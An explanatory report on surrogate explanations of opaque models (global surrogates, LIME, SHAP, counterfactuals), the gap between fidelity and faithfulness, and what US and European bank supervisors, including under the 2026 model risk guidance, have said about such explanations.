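# What regulators have accepted as surrogate explanations of opaque models, and lessons for AI audits

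## Surrogate explanations and the questions regulators put to them

A surrogate explanation is an account of an opaque model that works through a simpler approximation of it. A model is opaque when people cannot follow its path from input to output by reading it, because of its size or form or because its owner keeps it secret. Banks use opaque models to decide who gets credit, and supervisors and courts have had to judge explanations of those models for years. Developers of the most capable AI models now produce evidence of a similar kind, for instance through replacement models, which are more readable networks that stand in for parts of a language model. The BIS, in *Managing explanations* (2025), counts the limited explainability of complex AI models among the serious problems facing financial institutions and their regulators. (The BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which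 serves the world's central banks.)

A rejected loan applicant and a bank's model validator can want very different things from a surrogate explanation. When a bank refuses a loan because of a model's score, the applicant wants to know why, and US law requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The validator, who checks that the model works as intended and looks for its limits, wants to know whether the bank can rely on the model at all. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the same distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. An explanation method that goes wrong for one applicant in fifty may be good enough for the validator, but that applicant still gets a wrong explanation.

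### Imitating the whole model

A global surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate an opaque model over a whole population of inputs. Building one requires the opaque model's outputs but no access to its internals. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* uses car insurance pricing as its example and describes three steps: train the opaque model, run it on a second dataset and record its predictions, then fit a readable model to that dataset with those predictions as the target. The last step does not use the real outcomes. The readable model is usually a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a linear formula. In the notation of *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the analyst looks for a surrogate *g* of the opaque model *h* that keeps down both *L(g, h)*, the mismatch between the two models, and *R(g)*, a penalty for complexity.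 There is a trade-off between the two, because a larger tree matches the opaque model more closely but is harder to read.

Craven and Shavlik gave an early example in the mid-1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. An ordinary tree learner has few training cases left in the lower branches. TREPAN can generate new cases and query the network again, so it uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. It first expands the branch with the most remaining disagreement, estimated by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. In the experiments, it stopped at 15 internal nodes.

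Craven and Shavlik measured success by fidelity, the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network gave the same classification. Across four tasks, fidelity ranged from 85.7%, for recognising a type of DNA sequence, to 95.9%, for congressional voting records. On heart disease data it was 94.1%, and the tree was slightly less accurate than the network, classifying 81.8% of patients correctly compared with 84.5%.

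Where a model's output is a number, analysts usually measure fidelity with the statistic R²:

$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A value of 1 means that the surrogate *g* reproduces the opaque model *f* exactly, and a value near 0 means that it does no better than guessing the model's average output every time. A high value shows that the two models agree, but it doesn't directly measure how well either predicts real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. Against the actual costs, the surrogate reached an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. The surrogate therefore failed to capture the network's accuracy advantage over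 a linear model. A validator could not use a surrogate like this to judge whether a bank's complex model performs well enough to justify its complexity.

### LIME and the single decision

The refused customer only needs an explanation of how the model behaves around their own case. A local surrogate is a simple approximation of an opaque model around one input, which is easier to produce than a global surrogate that approximates the whole model. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) explains that a straight line can follow a short stretch of a winding boundary between approvals and refusals, but not the whole boundary.

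LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is the best-known method of this kind. It works as follows.

1. The analyst breaks the input into components that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for an image they are patches. For a loan file they could be the stated income, the existing debts and so on. A 1 marks a component that is present as in the original, and a 0 marks one that LIME has taken out or replaced with a neutral value.
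2. LIME makes a large number of altered copies of the input by switching off random sets of components. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one timing example.
3. The opaque model scores every copy.
4. Each copy receives a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
5. LIME selects a handful of components and fits a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares, so that nearby copies count for more than distant ones.

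The whole procedure is an attempt to solve

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the opaque model, *g* the linear model, *z* an altered copy and *z′* the same copy written as a string of ones and zeros. *D* measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as distance grows. The term Ω(*g*) rules out any linear model with more than a chosen number *K* of components. The coefficients of the selected *g* are the explanation. They are a feature attribution, meaning a score for each input that measures how much it contributed to one output.

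LIME can expose real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a fault that a validator could not have found from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

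But the explanation also depends on σ, *K*, the distance measure and the random draw of copies, none of which has anything to do with the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if the opaque model bends sharply even close to the input, no linear model may describe it well there. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. They also warn that features which matter near one input may not matter overall, so the validator cannot infer how the whole model works from one customer's explanation.

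### Shapley values and SHAP

A second way to produce feature attributions uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A Shapley value is a player's fair share of what a group earns together. In credit scoring, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the gap between an applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose a model uses only income and missed payments. The average applicant scores 600 and our applicant scores 500. The expected score would be 580 if we knew only the applicant's income, and 540 if we knew only the missed payments. If we add income first, it lowers the score by 20 points, and missed payments then lower it by another 80. If we add missed payments first, they lower it by 60, and income then lowers it by another 40. The order matters because the two inputs interact. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so income gets −30 and missed payments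 get −70, which add up to the whole gap of −100.

With more inputs the same calculation runs over every subset. For an input *i* in the full set of inputs *F*,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\bigr]$$

where *f_S(x)* is the output one would expect from knowing only the inputs in *S*. The bracket is what input *i* adds to that knowledge. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

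Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain models when Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number per input. They also proved that only Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties: together these add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy), an absent input gets zero (missingness), and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are (consistency). LIME with its usual settings does not produce Shapley values.

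SHAP also made the numbers easier to get. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which in practice means that the work can grow out of reach as inputs multiply. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's own regression will return Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and changes the weights to

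$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

with *M* the number of inputs and |*z′*| the number switched on. These weights no longer fall steadily with distance from the original. They are greatest for copies with nearly everything switched on or nearly everything switched off, since those isolate what single inputs do. Lundberg and Lee called the result Kernel SHAP. A later variant, Tree SHAP, exploits the structure of models built from decision trees.

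The uniqueness proof holds only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be "unknown", and that decision matters a good deal in lending. SHAP averages over other people's values, which requires a reference population, the group against which the method compares the applicant. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee calculate an input's contribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose an applicant earns £60,000 and the model awards one point per £1,000 of income. Income contributes +10 if the comparison is with all applicants, who earn £50,000 on average, and −10 if it is with approved applicants, who earn £70,000 on average. Both results satisfy the theorem, but under the second, income could appear among the reasons for refusal.

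Practical versions of SHAP also often assume that inputs vary independently. Income, debts and age are correlated in credit files, so the method may score combinations that no real applicant would have.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. They intended such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. None of these uses requires explaining the model's internal logic.

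Strictly speaking there is no surrogate here. The method looks for an altered input that gets the desired output from the opaque model itself, so anyone with access can check the statement by running the model again. The difficulty is that many such statements are true at once. A higher income might have secured the loan, and so might a smaller debt. Wachter and colleagues prefer the "closest possible world", the smallest change that does the job, and "smallest" depends on how one measures distance across inputs in different units. Their suggested default adds up the changes in all the inputs after dividing each by how much that input typically varies in the data:

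$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort much. The formula favours explanations that change only one or two inputs.

They tested the effect on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. One student had an earlier average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. To make the prediction exactly average, the explanation based on a plain distance measure lowered the earlier average to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged. For the same student and model, the default measure kept the earlier average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34. For two Black students, the explanation included changing their race to white, which revealed that the model's output depended on race, something a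 validator or regulator would want to know.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out any model of cause and effect. Their counterfactuals treat each input as if it could change on its own, but a person who earns £15,000 more has probably also changed jobs, which would reset their time in the current job, and that may be another input.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it explains, on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation correctly identifies what drove the model's output. Authors often use the two words interchangeably, which causes much confusion about surrogate explanations.

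Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the clearest illustration. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a person will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect in the linear model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that the inference does not follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could pick up race as a proxy for whatever it failed to capture. It could match most of the scores and still name an input that COMPAS never uses. (Whether COMPAS treats Black defendants fairly is a separate question, and a model can treat them badly without race among its inputs.)

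Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and one could use it directly. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore recommends inherently interpretable models, which are simple or constrained enough to read without a surrogate. The claim that explanations must be wrong needs a small correction, because a perfect surrogate can exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees, two types of model common in credit scoring, has an exactly equivalent single decision tree. However, that tree may be far too large to read, and merely deciding whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard. When the exact tree is short, Rudin's advice applies fully, since the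 bank could use the tree instead of the ensemble.

Experiments on language models show the same gap between matching answers and matching reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no reading questions, deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt, and recorded how far each deletion shifted each model's answer. The median agreement between pairs of models (R²) was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. The gap shrank when they compared only questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed where both models were right. Some of the agreement on answers therefore came from both models getting easy questions right.

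Faithfulness is much harder to measure than fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic and that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) divides any such measure into three parts: which altered inputs to try, how to judge the model's response to them, and how to combine the results. It also proves that three measures from the literature do not always rank explanations in the same order. A high faithfulness score from a vendor therefore means little unless the vendor also names the measure.

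Even plain fidelity can mislead when averaged over the wrong people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and the model refuses 1,000 of them. A global surrogate agrees with the model on 9,500 applicants, or 95%. That figure would be the same whether all or none of the 500 disagreements were among the refused applicants.

| The 500 disagreements | Agreement overall | Among the 9,000 approved | Among the 1,000 refused |
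|---|---|---|---|
| All among the approved | 95% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Spread evenly | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All among the refused | 95% | 100% | 50% |

The last row is troubling because the lender owes explanations to the refused applicants, and the surrogate would have approved half of them. The lender can't use it to explain those refusals. A surrogate that approved everybody would agree with the model 90% of the time.

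*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two checks that take little extra work: calculating fidelity separately for each class when the classes are unequal in size, and testing a local surrogate near the input it explains. Fidelity can vary widely between groups. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in the middle 80% of California's income distribution and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that middle range and about the same among the highest incomes, but only 0.289 among the lowest tenth. Lenders also refuse people at one end of a distribution, so a surrogate for a lending model could have low fidelity for the people refused. Even perfect fidelity for that group would not establish that the surrogate is faithful, because it could refuse the same people for different reasons.

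### What "accepted" can mean

People in the industry sometimes say that regulators "accept" SHAP, or LIME, or surrogates in general. The word covers at least four situations.

The strongest form of acceptance is approval in the text of a rule. An example is *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on Regulation B, the regulation on equal access to credit. The comment approves two methods for selecting the reasons for a refusal based on a credit scoring system. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, and a lender who uses either can cite the comment's text. The comment also approves any other method whose results are "substantially similar".

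A method has weaker standing when a regulator allows it only if it is validated. The regulator names no method, and the bank must show that its choice is sound. Guidance on model validation in banks works this way, with its focus on conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design and assumptions are well justified. Acceptance rests on one bank's evidence about one use of one model, so it does not extend to other banks.

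Another category is use without recorded objection, where lenders adopt a method and nobody can find a ruling, order or published finding against it. Much of what people say about regulators and explanation software describes only this lack of objection.

The fourth degree is rejection, and the CFPB commentary also includes examples of it. A creditor's stated reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Telling applicants that the lender used a credit report is not enough, and neither is listing the key factors that lowered their credit score. These rejections concern what the applicant is told, whatever software produced it, so a lender could use a respectable method and still send an unlawful notice.

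Treating these degrees as equivalent makes weak evidence look strong. Silence is the easiest to misread. An examiner who raises no objection may have found an explanation convincing, may never have looked at it, or may have had no enforceable standard to apply. The third possibility follows from *Model Risk Management* (2026), published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. In April 2026, the OCC and two other agencies replaced the model risk guidance that had stood since 2011. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The guidance also excludes generative AI. A bank that explains a generative model through a surrogate and hears nothing from its supervisor therefore has no grounds to treat the silence as approval.

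Regulators also accept a method for a particular purpose. The CFPB's two methods give a refused customer the reasons for one decision. They don't test whether the scoring model is sound, so the commentary gives a validator no evidence that it is.

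## What bank supervisors' guidance says about explaining models

Bank supervisors have written at length about how banks should check their models, but much less about how banks should explain them. In the United States, nearly all of it is guidance, which, unlike regulation, is not legally binding. But examiners have long used guidance to decide what to ask for, so banks have treated it as almost a requirement.

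The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, was the main US text for fifteen years. It predates LIME and SHAP, so the agencies could not have approved or rejected either method in it. But it set out what supervisors expected a bank to show before relying on any model, readable or opaque.

People disagree about how binding SR 11-7 was. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, takes this to mean that supervisors fully expected banks to follow the text, whatever its label. That probably describes how examinations went. But the act defines "rule" broadly and mainly requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress,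 so the finding did not turn SR 11-7 into a regulation that a bank could violate.

### Validation under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC divided model validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators review the documents and test results behind a model's design, ask why the developers chose its theory, variables and data, and compare it with alternatives. This is fairly straightforward for a traditional credit formula, because a validator can check in the list of coefficients that more missed payments lower the score. Banks use surrogate explanations partly to get a similar list for models that don't have one, such as an ensemble of a thousand decision trees.

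Sensitivity analysis is the closest thing in the 2011 text to a modern explanation method. The validator changes an input slightly and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount. A large jump suggests an unstable model. Changing several inputs together can reveal unexpected interactions, and extreme values show where the model stops working. LIME also starts from altered inputs, but it draws its explanation from a linear surrogate, whose fidelity to the original model needs checking. Sensitivity analysis avoids that check because the validator looks at the opaque model's own outputs. The drawback is that the results can't be reduced to a few numbers.

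Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened. It includes back-testing, in which the bank tests the model on data from a period not used to build it. Outcomes analysis doesn't require an explanation of the model, so it works equally well on opaque models. In lending, however, the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The OCC's August 2021 handbook on model risk for examiners describes the same difficulty with models used to detect money laundering. Nobody knows how much suspicious activity there was, so banks typically review by hand a sample of the activity that the model did not flag. A lender could do something similar by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse, although it would have to accept the losses.

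Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. The agencies wanted banks to review each model at least once a year, validate it again after any material change, and analyze overrides, where staff set aside the model's output. A high rate of overrides often means that the model needs work. Surrogate explanations can also go out of date. If a bank retrains its credit model in March but keeps explaining refusals with a surrogate it fitted in January, the explanations describe a model the bank no longer uses.

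The common principle behind these activities is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get the model changed. The agencies held that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in whether the model passes, know enough to criticise it, and have enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. The developer is a useful source of information about a model but should not be the only one.

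SHAP's results depend on the reference population, as the earlier example of the £60,000 earner showed, and the developer often chooses that population. A validator who receives only a finished chart cannot challenge the choice and may not know that there was one. To provide effective challenge, the validator needs the code, the reference data and permission to rerun the method with different settings.

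### Benchmarks and surrogates

Benchmarking, a long-standing supervisory practice, is easy to confuse with surrogate explanation. It compares a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from another model or data source. The OCC's handbook called this other model a benchmark, alternative or challenger model. Developers usually build one alongside the model they intend to use, and validators track both over time.

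A benchmark model independently predicts the real outcome, whereas a global surrogate learns to predict the opaque model's output. Suppose a software fault records missing debt figures as zero, and a credit model approves 300 applicants as if they owed nothing. A benchmark that uses debt figures from a credit bureau will disagree with the model about many of those applicants, which will prompt an investigation. A surrogate fitted to the faulty model's decisions will learn to approve them too. Its fidelity could be close to 100% because it reproduces the model's mistake, so a high fidelity score would not alert the validator to the fault.

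The 2011 guidance urged caution even with true benchmarks. If a model and its benchmark disagree, the bank should find out why, though the benchmark may be the one that is wrong. Agreement is evidence for the model, but the agencies warned against taking "a false degree of comfort" from it. Two models trained on the same flawed records can easily make the same errors. The warning applies with more force to a surrogate, which is designed to agree with the opaque model.

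If a short, readable scorecard used as a benchmark predicts defaults as well as the opaque model does, the validator may reasonably ask why the bank does not use the scorecard instead. Rudin makes this argument for inherently interpretable models. Under the 2011 text, banks were asked to compare their models with alternative approaches, but they could choose which to use.

### Models bought from vendors

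Many banks buy their models from vendors, who often keep the formulas secret. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to apply the same principles to these models as to their own, with some changes in method. Under their guidance, a bank should require the vendor to supply test results, a clear account of the model's limitations, and evidence about its design and intended use. The bank should then check the model's performance against its own customers' outcomes. The agencies accepted that a bank that cannot see the code may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

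Surrogate methods suit this situation in one respect, because LIME, Kernel SHAP and a global surrogate need only the ability to submit cases and read the scores. But nothing in the 2011 text allows a bank to substitute such a method for the vendor's evidence. For example, the guidance asked banks to find out how far the vendor's training data represents their own customers, and a bank can't learn from a surrogate which population that data came from. If the vendor also supplies the explanation software, the bank has a second product to validate. The agencies' principles covered vendor data and parameter values as well as complete models, so it would be hard to argue that they excluded explanation tools.

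How supervisors treat vendors may change soon. In November 2026, four US agencies gave the public more time to comment on proposed guidance about third-party risk (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### The questions of 2021

US agencies first asked directly about surrogate explanations in March 2021, when the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, CFPB and NCUA published their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, and the NCUA supervises credit unions. The agencies defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. They distinguished between explaining how a system works overall, which a validator wants to know, and explaining how it reached one outcome, which a refused applicant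 wants to know.

The agencies worried that a bank's managers might not be able to judge how a system would behave in unforeseen circumstances without some insight into how it generally works. They noted that researchers had developed "post-hoc" methods, which interpret a model's outputs rather than its design, and asked how banks use these methods to evaluate conceptual soundness, how common the methods are, and what their limitations are. The agencies did not name LIME or SHAP, and they did not say whether such methods work.

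The agencies described post-hoc methods as working on a model's outputs, but conceptual soundness concerns its design. This is the main difficulty with using surrogates in validation. For example, an attribution can show that a model gives heavy weight to the time of day at which someone applied for a loan, but a person who understands lending has to decide whether there is a good reason for this. The attribution is still useful because, without it, that person might never have known to ask.

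In the request, the agencies also asked about third-party AI, AI that updates itself as new data arrives, and the reasons lenders give refused applicants, which fall under consumer credit law. Self-updating systems are a particular problem for surrogates. The agencies observed that an independent review may lose its value once a system has changed, and the same would apply to any accompanying explanation.

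The Bank Policy Institute (2021) and the Institute of International Finance (2021), which both represent financial firms, replied to the agencies' question, as did FinRegLab (2021), a research organisation, and several civil rights and consumer groups. Such letters are evidence of what banks do and what their critics fear. Because they came from outside the agencies, they cannot show what regulators accept, although they are sometimes cited as if they did.

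The OCC went a little further in its August 2021 handbook, telling examiners that the theory and logic of a complex model may not be transparent, which can make its conceptual soundness difficult to evaluate. It said that how much explainability a model needs depends on its use and the risk involved. For significant decisions, such as those in credit underwriting, the bank should have a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions". Examiners were to discuss with management how the bank explored different approaches to find out whether its staff had that understanding.

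This left bank staff responsible for understanding the model. A bank could own excellent explanation software and still fall short if nobody there could say what the charts meant or where they went wrong. It could also satisfy an examiner without SHAP or LIME if its staff understood the model some other way. The handbook left room for surrogate explanations without approving any, and their value depended on what people learned from using them.

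Explainability remained a concern for the OCC in May 2022, when Kevin Greenfield, its deputy comptroller for operational risk, testified to a congressional task force on AI. He listed it first among four key risks, according to Mondaq's *Supervisory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC*.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, numbered both SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. In the handbook, the OCC had called for a thorough understanding of credit underwriting models. The new guidance has no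 equivalent sentence.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has a new sentence on how to evaluate conceptual soundness. In it, the agencies write that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This is the closest US bank supervisors have come to accepting surrogate explanations as evidence that a model is sound.

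It still falls short of approval. The agencies did not define "interpretability measure", which could mean SHAP values, the coefficients of a local surrogate, or a measure of how readable the model itself is, such as the number of branches in a decision tree. That last kind of measure would not involve a surrogate. The agencies named no method, set no minimum fidelity and asked for no test of faithfulness. They also joined interpretability measures and benchmarking with an "or", so a bank that took the sentence literally could choose whichever made its model look better. The two provide quite different evidence, because attributions describe what a model relies on, while a benchmark helps to show whether its predictions are any good.

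The agencies limit the damage somewhat in the next sentence, where they add that sound practice includes critical analysis of the quality and extent of the evidence from a model's development. A validator who took that seriously would ask how the bank fitted its surrogate, on which applicants, and how often the surrogate disagrees with the model about the people the model refuses. Read this way, the guidance accepts surrogate explanations only if the bank can show that they are good. But validators have to enforce this condition, because the agencies have given up most of their own means of enforcing it.

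The two texts also differ in ways that affect explanations less directly.

| Topic | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it are outside |
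| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose and method, and on how much it changes |
| Models of little importance | Less rigour | Identifying them and watching their performance may be enough |
| Effective challenge | Incentives (including pay), competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |
| Vendor models | Banks should require evidence of design and testing from the vendor | Banks may not receive code, data or methodology, but should develop an understanding of the model |

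Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, lists the narrower definition of a model among the main changes. This matters for surrogates because a surrogate is itself a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. Under the 2011 definition, a bank had good reason to treat the linear model that LIME fits, or a surrogate tree, as a separate model that needed its own validation. Under the 2026 definition, a bank could argue that a ten-branch tree is too simple to count as a model. A surrogate simple enough to read might therefore be exempt from the checks that would show whether it is accurate. The surrogate should probably still be analyzed critically as part of the evidence about the opaque model, but the guidance does not settle the point.

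#### What force it has

The agencies have promised not to criticise banks for departing from the new guidance, but a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Davis Polk, another law firm, calls this a backstop. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) also words the promise more narrowly than the OCC does, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

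Suppose a large bank uses an opaque model to lend to small businesses, its only evidence of the model's conceptual soundness is a set of SHAP charts, and many of the loans go bad. The guidance imposes no obligations, so examiners could not fault the bank simply for departing from it. They could still say that relying on those charts was an unsafe practice. The bank could not defend itself merely by pointing to the words "interpretability measures", because guidance that isn't binding doesn't protect the bank either.

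This weakens the 2026 sentence as evidence that the agencies accept surrogates. Under SR 11-7, a bank whose surrogate passed an examination could say that examiners had a detailed list of expectations and had found no fault with the surrogate. The 2026 document is the first in which the agencies mention interpretability measures by name, but it also tells banks they may ignore it.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking. State regulators have been providing some guidance for smaller banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers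 that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI.

### Generative and agentic AI

The guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including the tree ensembles and neural networks that lenders use to score applicants. It excludes language models and AI agents. The Federal Reserve's stated reason is that these technologies are new and changing quickly. It leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls they need.

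Reactions to this exclusion have been mixed. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance as making room for innovation. The opinion article in American Banker agrees that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful use of them, but it criticizes the agencies for removing one framework without supplying another. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks, on grounds of safety and soundness, how they test generative AI and who challenges it. If so, banks will be answering familiar questions with less idea of what counts as a satisfactory answer.

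The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, but the direction of federal policy has been fairly clear. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general were pressing Congress for stricter oversight.

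The OCC then addressed generative AI in a bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that the term, which follows an executive order, refers to the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest.

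*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use of AI by risk. Others include the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much autonomy the system has. According to the summary, the principles of model risk management "may be instructive", with changes to suit systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor updates continuously. The OCC also recognises that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law, but that the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

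The OCC puts the most weight on what a system can do. In its example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The simple agent might still be perfectly readable. Under this approach, a poor explanation is a reason for closer human oversight or tighter limits on what the system may do, but a good explanation does not by itself make a dangerous use safe. This seems sensible, and it also means that a bank has no particular standard of explanation to meet.

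Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, and that nothing in it creates an enforceable standard.

### Guidance outside the United States

Supervisors elsewhere have been more willing to say that a model must be explainable, and they have more power to insist on it for the "internal models" that large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Banks need a supervisor's permission to use these models, so a supervisor can refuse one it finds too opaque, whether or not the guidance it followed is binding.

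The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 and added a section on machine learning. The ECB wants these models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide creates no new law, but it sets out how the ECB interprets existing EU law when it decides on a bank's application. The performance requirement connects explanation with outcomes in a way that the US texts do not. To meet it, a bank has to compare its model with a simpler one, because SHAP charts cannot show whether the simpler model would have predicted losses equally well.

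The European Banking Authority, which works on common rules for EU banks, had made similar recommendations in its 2023 report on machine learning in capital models. It said that banks should avoid complexity that does not significantly improve prediction, and that the people responsible for a model, including senior managers, should understand it well enough for their role. The report, which is not binding, mentions Shapley values among the techniques that banks told the authority they were using, but does not endorse them.

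Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, and its central bank, the Bundesbank, consulted on machine learning in risk models in 2021 and published their conclusions in 2022. They regarded explanation techniques as a promising way to make opaque models less opaque, but pointed out that these techniques are themselves models, with their own assumptions and weaknesses. This is the clearest official statement of a point that the US definitions only imply. It follows that a bank that relies on a surrogate should be able to say what the surrogate assumes and when it fails, just as it should for the underlying model.

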